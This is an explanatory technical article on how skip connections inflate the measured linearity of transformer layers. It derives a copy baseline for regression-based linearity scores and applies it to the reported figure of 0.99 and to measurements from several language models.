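# How skip connections raise the measured linearity of transformer layers

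## Transformer blocks, skip connections and what "linear" means

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. A stack of blocks then changes these vectors step by step. A map between vectors is linear if it multiplies every vector by the same fixed matrix. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) reported that the step from one layer's vectors to the next is almost perfectly linear in models such as GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM, with a linearity score of 0.99 out of a possible 1. This result is puzzling because every block contains several nonlinear operations.

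Skip connections explain part of the measured linearity. A block adds what it computes to a copy of its input vector, and copying is perfectly linear. Any linearity score that compares a block's input with its output therefore reflects the copy as well as what the block computed.

### Where the copy enters

A transformer block has two sublayers, attention and feed-forward. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a matching score with the other tokens and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The sublayer then outputs a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. This would be linear if the weights were fixed, but they depend on the input. The feed-forward sublayer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's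 vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The textbook choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Layer normalisation is the third nonlinear operation. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. Doubling the input leaves the output almost unchanged, whereas a linear map would double it.

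Most current models normalise the input of each sublayer, an arrangement with the name pre-norm, which Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, describe as the standard. Writing LN for layer normalisation, x for a token's vector before the block and y for its vector after, a pre-norm block computes

a = Attention(LN(x))

f = FeedForward(LN(x + a))

y = x + a + f

The x in the last line is the copy, and the skip connection is the path that carries it past the sublayers. The block's update is a + f, which it adds to the copy. For many tokens, with the inputs stacked as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs as the rows of Y, the update is U = Y − X. The full map is the whole step from x to y, including the copy. Because a also depends on the other tokens' vectors, a prediction of y from x alone lacks some of the information used to compute y.

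Applying the last equation at each block in turn shows that the vector at any depth is the token embedding plus every update so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The embedding stays unchanged in the sum, a property usually called identity mapping, which Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss in *mHC*. The sum also tends to grow with depth, so each new update becomes smaller relative to the stream, as *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) points out. In a late block, the copied input may therefore make up most of the output, whatever the sublayers do.

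### Post-norm blocks and newer skip paths

The original transformer, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), instead normalised after the addition, so each sublayer's output was LN(x + Sublayer(x)). BERT, a language model that fills in masked words, has the same post-norm design. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved, for a simplified transformer at the start of training, that post-norm gives large gradients near the output layer while pre-norm gives well-behaved ones. That makes pre-norm easier to train. The survey *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes post-norm as typical of BERT-like models and pre-norm as the more popular choice for generative ones.

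The difference matters for any linearity score, because a post-norm block rescales the copy. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, showed that the normalised sum splits exactly into separate terms:

LN(x + a) = g(x) + g(a) + β

Here g subtracts a vector's own mean, divides by the standard deviation of the whole sum x + a, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor; β is a learned constant. A linear map can include the multiplication but not the division, because the divisor changes from token to token. So output minus input no longer equals what the sublayer produced, and even if the sublayer contributed nothing, the map from input to output would not necessarily be exactly linear.

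In BERT, the copy still dominates the attention block's output. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the lengths of the terms and found that other tokens supplied an average of 18.8% of the output in BERT-base, ranging from 1.3% to 61.3%. Earlier work had assumed an even split between attention and the skip connection. The remaining 81% includes each token's attention to itself as well as the copy, but they also found that the skip connections pass on much larger vectors than attention produces.

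Some recent models have dropped the plain copy. The large model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps several parallel streams per token and, at each layer, mixes them with a small matrix whose entries are non-negative and whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Every new stream is a weighted average of the old ones plus a share of the layer's output. The model computes this matrix partly from the input, so the skip path is not strictly linear. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) instead describes a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs, with weights that differ by token. In both designs, subtracting the input from the output no longer isolates what the layer computed, so anyone measuring the linearity of such a model needs a new definition of copying.

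### Four claims under one word

Strictly, a function f is linear if f(x + z) = f(x) + f(z) and f(cx) = c·f(x) for all vectors x and z and every number c. An affine map is a linear map plus a constant vector. "Transformers are linear" can stand for at least four different claims:

- The residual stream is a sum of the embedding and the sublayer outputs. For pre-norm models this is true by construction.
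- One affine map turns every x into the right y. This is false as an exact statement, though it may hold approximately over the inputs that occur in practice.
- Near a given input, small changes in x produce proportional changes in y. The matrix that links them is the Jacobian, and it can differ from one input to the next. Any smooth function behaves this way if the changes are small enough, so the open matter is how far the approximation reaches.
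- Two layers hold similar representations, meaning that they arrange the same tokens in a similar pattern. This concerns two sets of vectors and leaves open what function connects them.

The block y = x + ReLU(x), where x is a single number rather than a vector, shows how the senses of "linear" differ. Its output is a sum by construction. No single multiplier fits every input, since y equals x below zero and 2x above it. Near any input except zero, however, the function is exactly linear, with a slope of 1 or 2. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the correlation between x and y is 0.986, so x and y would score as nearly alike on a measure of similarity.

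People most easily mistake the fact that the residual stream is a sum for the claim that a single linear map takes earlier states to later ones. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the stream has a "deeply linear structure", and John Hewitt responds to this way of speaking in his note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He considers the steering vector, a fixed vector v that researchers add to the stream at some layer to change a model's behaviour. If later states were linear in earlier ones, adding v would shift them by the same amount every time. The shift varies because each later sublayer receives a changed input and recomputes its output through nonlinear steps, and the attention sublayers also draw on other tokens. It varies even in the one-number block, where adding 2 to an input of −1 raises the output by 3, while adding 2 to an input of 1 raises it by 4.

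Hewitt also argues that if a transformer were linear because its state is a weighted sum of its sublayer outputs, every neural network would be linear in the same sense. Even without skip connections, a network's current state is a weighted sum of all its sublayer outputs, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest.

This does not refute Elhage and colleagues' use of the structure, because they were describing the channel between sublayers. One sublayer's output matrix and a later one's input matrix can be multiplied together into "virtual weights" that connect the two directly, at least if layer normalisation is set aside, as they did. These weights describe how an update travels, not whether the sublayer that produced it was linear. Hewitt also accepts that adding vectors to the stream often works in practice, and suggests that training with skip connections may favour functions for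 which it does. He advises judging such methods by their results rather than citing the architecture to justify them.

### Scoring a linear fit

Researchers usually use regression to measure how closely one affine map approximates a block. They run text through the model and collect the vectors before and after the block in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per token. They then subtract each column's mean from that column, which removes the constant part and makes an affine map linear. Least squares then finds the matrix A that minimises the sum of the squared entries of the fit error, Y − XA.

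The Frobenius norm gives the size of a whole matrix: square every entry, add the squares up and take the square root. With ‖·‖ for this norm, the share of the variance of Y that the linear map explains is

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XA‖² / ‖Y‖²

A perfect fit scores 1. Predicting the mean every time scores 0.

Suppose four tokens have the input vectors (13, 3), (13, −3), (7, 3) and (7, −3), whose mean is (10, 0). Suppose also that the block adds 1 to a token's first coordinate when its two centred coordinates have the same sign, and subtracts 1 when the signs differ. This update does not change the mean.

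| Centred input | Update | Centred output |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (1, 0) | (4, 3) |
| (3, −3) | (−1, 0) | (2, −3) |
| (−3, 3) | (−1, 0) | (−4, 3) |
| (−3, −3) | (1, 0) | (−2, −3) |

The update depends on the combination of the two coordinates and has no correlation with either one alone. The best least-squares matrix A is therefore the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and the fit error is the entire update. The squared entries of the update sum to 4 and those of the centred output to 76, so the full-map score is R² = 1 − 4/76, or about 0.947. If the same regression is fitted with the update as its target, the best linear map predicts zero for every token, so the update score is 0.

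Without centring, the score would be inflated further: the same fit would score 1 − 4/476, or about 0.992. The 476 is the sum of the squared entries of the raw outputs, and most of it comes from the first coordinate, which is near 10 in all four vectors.

The overall R² also weights each coordinate by its variance. In the example, the first coordinate has an R² of 0.9 and the second fits perfectly. The overall R² of 0.947 is their average, weighted slightly toward the first because it varies more. The weights can be very uneven in real models. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) found one output coordinate in GPT-2 with about a hundred times the median variance, so it reports the median R² of the individual coordinates alongside the overall figure.

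The fitting procedure can also make a score too low. On one early GPT-2 feed-forward sublayer, without its skip connection, Whipp obtained an R² of 0.95 by solving the least-squares problem exactly, but only about 0.25 by training a linear layer for 3,000 steps. The lower score was due to slow training, not nonlinearity. Whipp also scores each map on tokens not used in the fit, a sensible precaution against overfitting when a matrix for 768-number vectors has about 590,000 adjustable entries.

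### How much would copying alone score?

In the four-token example, predicting that the output equals the input also scores 0.947, so the fitted map did no better than this copy baseline. For a real block, we need to measure how much of the score copying alone would produce, and how well a linear map predicts the update that remains after subtracting the input. Zhao, Pascual and colleagues avoided the effect of copying early on in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) by fitting linear approximations to the cores of BERT's sublayers, before the skip connection adds the input back.

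The source of a high linearity score matters for interpretability methods such as the logit lens, which applies a model's final prediction step to a vector from a middle layer to see which word the model ranks highest at that point. Hewitt observes that the architecture doesn't guarantee this is valid, because it would require a linear relation between the middle layers and the last. A measured score of 0.99 is much weaker support for such a relation if most of it comes from the skip connection copying each layer's input to its output.

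Razzhigaev and colleagues used their linearity score to choose which layers to prune or replace with linear maps. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) examines the same kind of replacement, with block-level R² values from 0.17 to 0.93 in Mistral 7B. For pruning, a score that mostly reflects copying could still identify the right layer to remove, because a block with a tiny update may be safe to delete even if that update is thoroughly nonlinear. Such a block does little, so replacing it with a fitted matrix would gain nothing over keeping only the skip connection. Zhao and colleagues saw a related effect in BERT, where swapping adjacent layers reduced accuracy by only 2% on average, which they attributed mainly to the skip connections.

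Linear models of depth, which describe the passage through many blocks as a chain of matrices, depend most on the linearity scores. Each matrix acts on the output of the ones before it, and *Variance Is Not Importance* reports that linear maps fit later blocks less well once earlier blocks have been replaced by linear maps.

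## How copying the input raises a regression score

One formula relates the full-map score, the update score and the copy baseline for any block whose output is its input plus an update. This is because predicting the output and predicting the update by regression give the same error, which the two scores divide by different totals.

### One fit error, two scores

Let X hold the centred inputs, U the centred updates and Y = X + U the centred outputs. A linear map with matrix A then has the fit error

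Y − XA = X + U − XA = U − X(A − I)

where I is the identity matrix. Write B for A − I, and the right-hand side becomes the error of predicting the update with the matrix B. Every A has exactly one matching B, so a search over all A and a search over all B run through the same errors and reach the same minimum. The best matrix for the output is simply the best matrix for the update plus the identity. Call the squared size of this shared minimum E:

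E = min ‖Y − XA‖² = min ‖U − XB‖²

The full-map score divides E by the size of the output, and the update score divides it by the size of the update:

R²(Y) = 1 − E / ‖Y‖²

R²(U) = 1 − E / ‖U‖²

The relative update size, r = ‖U‖ / ‖Y‖, converts one into the other:

1 − R²(U) = (1 − R²(Y)) / r²

If the update is a tenth the size of the output, the square of that ratio, r², is 0.01, so the unexplained share of the update is a hundred times that of the output.

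When B = 0, the map copies the input and leaves the whole update as error, so the formula gives a score of 1 − r², the copy baseline. Least squares minimizes the error over all B, including B = 0, so the full-map score R²(Y) cannot fall below this baseline on the tokens used for the fit. A block with r = 0.1 therefore scores at least 0.99, even if no linear map can predict any of its update.

Rearranging the formula shows what the update score measures:

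R²(U) = (R²(Y) − (1 − r²)) / r²

The update score is the fitted linear map's improvement over copying the input, divided by the improvement that a perfect prediction would achieve.

| Relative update size r | Copy baseline | Update score if R²(Y) = 0.99 | Update score if R²(Y) = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.996 |

A full-map score of 0.99 is thus compatible with an update that has no linear part and with one that is almost entirely linear. Rounding also matters for blocks with small updates, where two decimal places are too few to recover the update score even if r is known exactly. At r = 0.2, a score printed as 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which puts the update score between 0.625 and 0.875.

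Least squares fits each output coordinate separately, so the same relation holds with a different r for each coordinate. A high-variance coordinate that receives small updates therefore has a high floor and a large weight in the overall score.

### Three blocks with known answers

Blocks that act on a single number show how the two scores can disagree in either direction. Let x follow a standard normal distribution, and let h = (x² − 1)/√2. Then h has mean 0 and variance 1, and it is uncorrelated with x even though x determines it. A linear function of x can therefore predict x perfectly but explains none of the variance in h.

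| Block | Update u | Output y | r | Copy baseline | R²(Y) | R²(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0.1h | x + 0.1h | 0.10 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0 |
| (b) | 0.5x | 1.5x | 0.33 | 0.889 | 1 | 1 |
| (c) | −0.95x + 0.1h | 0.05x + 0.1h | 8.5 | −72 | 0.20 | 0.989 |

Block (a) computes a purely nonlinear function, and its full-map score of 0.990 comes entirely from the copied input. Block (b) stretches its input by half, which is a linear operation, and both of its scores are 1.

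In block (c), the update score is the misleading one. The block adds the same nonlinear term h as block (a) but also removes 95% of its input. The output has a variance of 0.0125, of which 0.01 comes from h, so the output is mostly nonlinear and the full-map score of 0.20 describes it well. But the update also contains −0.95x, and removing input is as linear as copying it. This term makes up nearly all of the update's variance and raises the update score to 0.989.

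Unless the fit is perfect, the update score is lower than the full-map score when r is below 1 and higher when r is above 1. Expanding the size of the output shows when each happens:

‖Y‖² = ‖X‖² + 2⟨X, U⟩ + ‖U‖²

⟨X, U⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The update is larger than the output when ⟨X, U⟩ is less than −½‖X‖². This means that the part of the update pointing against the input cancels more than half of the input.

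Some real blocks erase part of their input. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's update and its input in Llama 3.1 70B. A negative value means that the update points partly against the input. They found mostly negative values through much of the first half of the model, then a sharp change near the middle to positive values, which they interpret as strengthening existing features. Case (c) requires a large update as well as a negative cosine.

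The first block of a model is a more likely place to find it. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured the angle between a token's vectors before and after each layer of Pythia-410m, a 24-layer model. In the first and last layers the angle was close to a right angle. When input and output are perpendicular, the update is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with those two vectors as its other sides, so it is longer than the output. For such a layer, subtracting the input would raise the linearity score rather than lower it. (The last angle may partly reflect the model's final normalisation, since the last vector in these data is the one just before the output head.)

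### When the two fits have different errors

The derivation assumes that the fitting method can add the identity to its matrix without a penalty. Ridge regression breaks this assumption because it penalises large matrix entries to prevent overfitting. Fitting Y this way pulls A towards zero and so away from copying the input, whereas fitting U pulls B towards zero and so towards copying it. In block (a), a penalty equal to a tenth of the input's variance shrinks the fitted slope from 1 to 0.91 and lowers the full-map score to 0.982, below the score of 0.990 for copying. Penalising the distance between A and the identity instead would make the two fits agree again.

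Limiting the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions it can pass on, has a larger effect because the identity needs full rank. If A is limited to rank 1 in the four-token example, it can keep only one of the two coordinates, and the full-map score drops from 0.947 to 0.474. A rank-1 map fitted to the update doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't have to copy the input.

If both regressions use the same uncentred inputs and neither has an intercept, their errors are still equal, because adding the identity to the update's matrix gives the matrix for the full map. But without an intercept, the map may be unable to produce the constant part of the update. If the score still divides by the variance around the mean, the full-map score can then fall below 1 − r² and the update score below zero. The errors differ only if one regression has an intercept and the other does not.

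The regression can reproduce the copied input exactly only if its predictor is the same vector that the skip connection copies. A regression from the normalised input LN(x) cannot do this, since no fixed matrix recovers x from LN(x) for every token. The score from copying is a guaranteed floor only on the tokens used for the fit. On other tokens, an overfitted map can do worse than copying, which gives a negative update score.

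### Choosing a baseline

Copying is one of several possible baselines. Subtracting XM from the output, for any fixed matrix M, changes the regression target but leaves E the same, for the same reason as with the identity. Only the score's denominator therefore depends on M. Setting M = 0 gives the ordinary full-map score, which compares the fit with predicting the mean, and setting M = I gives the update score.

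Another baseline is M = cI, which multiplies every token's vector by the same number c. The best c is ⟨X, Y⟩ / ‖X‖², and the baseline score is then the squared cosine similarity between X and Y, treating each matrix as one long vector. In block (b), exact copying scores 0.889 and rescaled copying scores 1, so a perfectly linear update may do nothing except rescale the input. With only one coordinate, every linear map is a rescaled copy, so this baseline is informative only for vectors with two or more coordinates.

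Discounting rescaling is reasonable because pre-norm models discard a vector's length before each sublayer. A block that only stretched its input would leave the next sublayer's normalised input unchanged, though later updates would become smaller relative to the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reports that layer outputs often correlate strongly with their inputs, especially early in training, so that a layer acts much like a multiplier on the stream. The paper's proposed architecture keeps only the component of each layer's output that is perpendicular to its input. However, it does this separately for each token, and scaling by a factor that varies between tokens is not multiplication by a fixed matrix. Subtracting these rescaled copies would therefore change the fit error as well as the denominator.

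The baseline should also match how the model was built. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, trained a small 12-layer model on Shakespeare's text while multiplying the copied vector by a factor γ at each of a block's two additions. At γ = 0.75, a block passes on 0.75² = 0.56 of its input x, so output minus input contains −0.44x by design. The ratio of update size to stream size was 0.82 at γ = 0.75, compared with 0.32 at γ = 1. Part of this difference comes from shrinking the copy, and subtracting 0.56x instead of x would remove that part.

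An untrained network is a different kind of comparison, because its update can also be partly linear. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2. If z follows a standard normal distribution, the first term has variance 0.25, the second has variance 0.091, and the two are uncorrelated, so about 73% of the variance is linear. A wide feed-forward layer with random ReLU units and normally distributed inputs should therefore have an update score near 0.73 before any training, so a trained layer with that score has not necessarily learned anything linear.

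Gahtan and colleagues compared trained and randomly initialised models on a related quantity, effective depth, which summarises how much the vectors differ between layers. Divided by the number of layers, it would be 1 if every layer held an unrelated representation. It was 0.047 in the trained Llama-3.1-8B and averaged 0.035 over five random initialisations of the same architecture. For OLMo-2-7B, the values were 0.037 and 0.036. In all seven models they tested, the trained value fell outside the narrow random range, above it in some and below it in others. Even so, most of the similarity between layers was present without training.

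### Is the copy part of the layer?

One objection to the update score is that the skip connection is part of the layer, so if x + u is nearly linear in x, the layer is nearly linear. The next block receives x + u, not u alone. Similarly, Gahtan and colleagues chose to measure the accumulated stream because later computation receives it and pruning methods act on it.

Scoring the full stream, including the copied input, is right for questions about what later layers receive. If a fitted matrix reproduces the stream with 1% squared error, that error is the same size whether the skip connection or the sublayers made the fit easy.

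A high score is weak evidence that training produces linear layers, because the skip connection that raises it has no trained weights. A block with r = 0.1 would score 0.99 even if its sublayers added only random noise, so it would score at least that high whatever it had learned. Evidence about learning has to come from comparing the part of the score above the copy baseline with the same part for an untrained network.

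The split between copy and update might only reflect how the function is written. Suppose a feed-forward layer of the same size but with no skip connection could compute x + f(x) by itself. The two layers would then behave identically but have different "updates", so a score based on the update would depend on notation.

In *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, Mijoski and Karbevski (2026) proved that a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the kind of network in a feed-forward sublayer, usually cannot absorb its skip connection exactly. They considered layers without constant terms, as in LLaMA and Mistral, and found that whether the MLP can do so depends on the activation function. Their result extends an earlier one for ReLU alone, from *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need* (Karbevski and Mijoski, 2026).

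Many current models use gated layers, such as SwiGLU and GeGLU, in which each hidden unit multiplies two quantities computed from the input. Near zero, both quantities shrink in proportion to the input, so halving a small input reduces the layer's output to a quarter or less. Since a copy of the input would only halve, the layer cannot produce one near zero, whatever its weights or width. The same reasoning applies to squared ReLU, and the proof extends to stacks of layers.

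In special cases, plain ReLU and GELU layers can produce the copy themselves. Both functions are the sum of z/2 and a part that is the same for z and −z, so reversing the sign of a hidden unit's input weights changes only the linear part. Reversing a suitable set of units can add exactly x to the output, but only if their weights satisfy d² equations at once, where d is the length of x. Randomly chosen weights have zero probability of doing so. For almost all weights, adding d hidden units is enough. Both functions satisfy σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so pairs of units with opposite input weights can produce the copy. In a layer with the common width of 4d, that means 25% more units.

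These theorems concern a layer that computes its update from x directly. Pre-norm blocks compute it from a normalised x, which gives a simpler argument. Layer normalisation removes almost all of the input's scale, so multiplying a token's vector by a large number t barely changes the update but multiplies the copy by t. The block's output divided by t therefore approaches x as t grows, and someone who knew only the function could recover the copy this way.

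So the split is a property of the function, but this does not mean the copy matters on real text. The proofs show that two functions cannot agree on every possible input, but the inputs where they differ may never occur in practice. Mijoski and Karbevski note that two layers can approximate each other to any tolerance and still be different functions. In case (c), the function contains an exact copy by the same definition, but the update removes nearly all of it. The copy's contribution to the output on real inputs depends on the sizes and directions of the updates.

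### How large updates are in language models

We can estimate how fast updates shrink relative to the growing stream by considering only addition. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple model in which every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. The expected squared length of the stream after l layers is l, so the latest update is about 1/√l as long as the stream. At layer 25, the update would be a fifth as long as the stream, and the copy baseline would be 0.96.

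A trained model could compensate by producing larger updates in later layers, but weight decay and normalisation make this harder. Pre-norm blocks normalise their inputs, so a layer can produce a larger output only through larger weights. Weight decay, a standard part of training, penalises large weights. Figliolia and Millidge add that normalisation also removes the length of each token's vector from the layer's input. A layer can therefore match the stream's length on average but will add too much for some tokens and too little for others.

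Studies of trained models find that the stream grows. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weak effect of deep layers in Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models to output variance that grows exponentially with depth under pre-norm. But exponential growth alone would not shrink the relative update size r. If each block multiplied the stream's squared length by the same factor g, with updates perpendicular to their inputs, r² would be 1 − 1/g at every depth. A shrinking r implies slower growth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the growth as sub-exponential. It also reports that, among models trained with 12 to 32 layers and no other differences, the deeper ones had higher variance at the last layer.

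Gahtan and colleagues directly measured r, the size of each update divided by the size of the stream after it, in six models and averaged it over layers. The last three columns below are calculated: the average predicted by the model of independent, equal updates, the copy baseline for the measured average, and the update score that corresponds to a full-map score of 0.99.

| Model | Layers | Measured ratio | Independent equal updates | Copy baseline | Update score if R²(Y) = 0.99 |
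|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

At these sizes, copying accounts for most of a high full-map score, but a score of 0.99 would still imply a fairly linear update in an average layer of the shallower models. The same score is the weakest evidence of a linear update in the 64-layer model.

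The simple model's predictions are surprisingly close to the measured ratios, even though Gahtan and colleagues found that updates in neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, which contradicts its assumptions. Some of the agreement may be luck, but it suggests that repeated addition is enough to explain an average update of this size.

These ratios are rough substitutes for r. Gahtan and colleagues first averaged the vectors of all tokens in a passage, which removes the differences between tokens that a per-token regression must predict. They also do not mention centring the vectors for this ratio. A single average also leaves out the variation between layers. Because the copy baseline depends on r², a few layers with large updates can have much lower baselines than the one calculated from the average.

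The profile of Llama 3.1 70B is far from flat. Csordás and colleagues measured it on ten maths problems and found fairly steady relative updates through the first half, a sharp drop near the middle, especially in attention, and a rise in the last few layers. Copying should therefore inflate the full-map score most in the second half, before those final layers. Their ratio, s, divides the update by the input rather than the output, so it needs converting before it can serve as r. If φ is the angle between update and input, then for one token

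r = s / √(1 + 2s·cos φ + s²)

An update half as long as its input gives r = 0.45 if it is perpendicular to the input, and r = 0.58 if its cosine with the input is −0.5. The erasing layers in the first half of the model therefore have a larger r, and a lower copy baseline, than perpendicular updates of the same length relative to the input would give.

Liu and colleagues' angles give an estimate of the copy baseline for individual tokens. In the middle layers of Pythia-410m, most tokens' vectors turned by about 0.45 radians (26 degrees) per layer and changed little in length. An update that turns a vector this far without changing its length is about 0.45 times as long as the vector, which gives a copy baseline of about 0.80. Even a copy rescaled separately for each token would leave sin²(0.45), or 19%, of the squared length unexplained. Across Pythia models of different depths, the average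 angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, a steeper decline than independent updates would produce. Copying should therefore explain more of each layer's output in deeper models of the same family.

The first token of a text can distort all of these figures. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gahtan and colleagues found that the vector at the first position reaches 310 times the normal length at layer 2. Its squared length is then 96,100 times the normal value, so in a 512-token passage that one token would supply more than 99% of the total. Centring would barely help, because the mean stays far from such an extreme vector. Liu and colleagues found that a small group of tokens, 0.4% in Pythia-410m, stops changing early in the network, and those they checked were the first tokens of documents. If a very long vector passes through a layer almost unchanged, both r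 and the full-map score mainly reflect the copying of that token. Leaving first tokens out of both measurements would show how the layer processes the rest of the text.

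## The reported linearity score of 0.99 and its value without the skip connection

Razzhigaev and colleagues describe their 0.99 as a Procrustes similarity, but their version allows any matrix, which makes it the same as the full-map score R²(Y). Procrustes analysis, a standard way to compare two sets of points, normally allows only rotations, reflections and a change of overall scale. Under those rules, a score of 0.99 would mean that a layer almost preserves the shape of the cloud of token vectors.

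### From rotations to any matrix

Classical Procrustes analysis centres X and Y and divides each by its Frobenius norm, giving X̃ and Ỹ, which both have norm 1. It then finds the orthogonal matrix Q and the scale factor s that minimise ‖sX̃Q − Ỹ‖². An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. The Procrustes function in the Python library SciPy uses this method.

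Expanding the square gives

‖sX̃Q − Ỹ‖² = s² − 2s·tr(QᵀX̃ᵀỸ) + 1

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The best Q makes the trace equal to ν, the sum of the singular values of X̃ᵀỸ (the factors by which that matrix stretches vectors along its main directions). The best s is then also ν, which leaves an error of 1 − ν². The Procrustes similarity is therefore ν².

The linearity score replaces sQ with an unrestricted matrix A:

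linearity score = 1 − min ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²

Dividing X by its norm has no effect here, because A can multiply the lost factor back in. Dividing Y by its norm divides the squared error by ‖Y‖². The result is

linearity score = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖² / ‖Y‖² = R²(Y)

Razzhigaev and colleagues chose the normalisation because the scale of the vectors varies between layers and they wanted a score between 0 and 1. R² on centred data is already independent of scale and lies between 0 and 1, so the copy baseline of 1 − r² also applies to the linearity score.

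The orthogonal version also scores at least as high as copying the input would, because the identity matrix is orthogonal. With a free scale factor, this lower bound is the squared cosine similarity between X and Y, which is the score of a rescaled copy. Some software leaves out the scale factor. The Python library nidl, for example, computes the R² of a purely orthogonal fit, which can be negative and has a lower bound of exactly 1 − r².

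The rotation that best aligns one layer's features with the next layer's may be close to no rotation. Without skip connections, one layer could rotate every feature and the next could work in the rotated coordinates. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) argues that skip connections prevent this, since each block adds its update to the old features in their old coordinates. An orthogonal score for two adjacent layers would then mostly measure the features that the skip connection copied.

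After the copy is subtracted, an orthogonal score measures how close the update is to a rotated and rescaled copy of the input, which a linear update need not be. Suppose the inputs vary equally and independently along 1,000 coordinates, and a block doubles ten of them and leaves the rest unchanged. This operation is linear, so the linearity score is 1 for both the output and the update. The Procrustes similarity is 0.990 for the output but only 0.01 for the update. It falls because the update has lost 990 of the input's 1,000 dimensions, which no rotation can do, and not because the block is nonlinear.

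The relation between the full-map score and the update score also fails for orthogonal fits, because it depends on adding the identity to the fitted matrix, and an orthogonal matrix plus the identity is usually not orthogonal. Without a scale factor, an orthogonal fit to the update is even worse. If the input is ten times the size of the update, a rotation of the input is also ten times the size of the update, so the R² for the update is at most −80.

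*Deja Vu* (2023), a paper on speeding up language models, reports that in the OPT family the cosine similarity between a sublayer's input and its output was close to 1 when the output included the input copied by the skip connection, but close to 0 between the input and the update alone. The input was much longer than the update, except in the first layer. A cosine near 0 rules out an update that mostly rescales the input, but the update could still be perfectly linear. For example, rotating every vector by 90 degrees is linear, and each rotated vector has a cosine of 0 with its original.

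### What the 2024 study found

Razzhigaev and colleagues fitted a separate matrix to each pair of adjacent layers in a range of pretrained decoders, which are transformers that generate text from left to right. The linearity scores were close to 1 for the layers of every model.

They noticed the problem with the copy themselves. They measured the norm of each block's contribution to the residual stream, found it remarkably low, and offered this as a partial explanation of the scores. When they subtracted neighbouring layers' vectors and scored the difference, linearity dropped significantly. (They describe subtracting the later layer from the earlier one, which gives −U instead of U, but the sign doesn't affect a linear fit.) They plot the drop layer by layer and give no number for it in the text, but they comment that the linearity is "not as straightforward as it is initially estimated".

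For a full-map score of 0.99 to correspond to an update score of 0.5, the update must be about 14% the size of the output. That is smaller than the average update in any of the six models that Gahtan and colleagues measured. A large drop from 0.99 therefore implies that the updates are small, as well as poorly fit by a linear map.

The paper's abstract attributes the drop in linearity without the skip connection to the low norm of the layers' output, which only partly explains it. Small updates allow a large gap between the two scores, but only if the updates are partly nonlinear.

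A single score per layer also hides differences between tokens. If all tokens were equally far from the mean, a matrix could predict 99% of them perfectly, do no better than predicting the mean on the other 1%, and still score 0.99. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that a few tokens had much larger fit errors than the rest. They suggest that rare features on a few tokens trigger strongly nonlinear processing that matters for the model's behaviour.

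They also suggest that a series of linear transformations might together encode complicated nonlinear representations. Taken literally, this is impossible, since a chain of linear maps is itself linear. Any nonlinearity in the whole model has to come from the part that the linear fits leave unexplained, which can add up across layers. If each of 32 layers left 1% of the variance unexplained, and the errors were independent and passed through later layers unchanged in relative size, the linear chain would fail to explain about a third of the variance at the end.

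### Opposite trends from two different scores

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the average linearity score fell gradually during pretraining, both in models with public checkpoints (copies saved during training) and in small models they trained themselves. Fine-tuning seemed to have the opposite effect. Linearity rose in all 28 combinations of seven models, from the OPT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, and four tasks. Three of the tasks came from the language-understanding benchmark SuperGLUE, and the fourth was reward modeling, in which a model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer.

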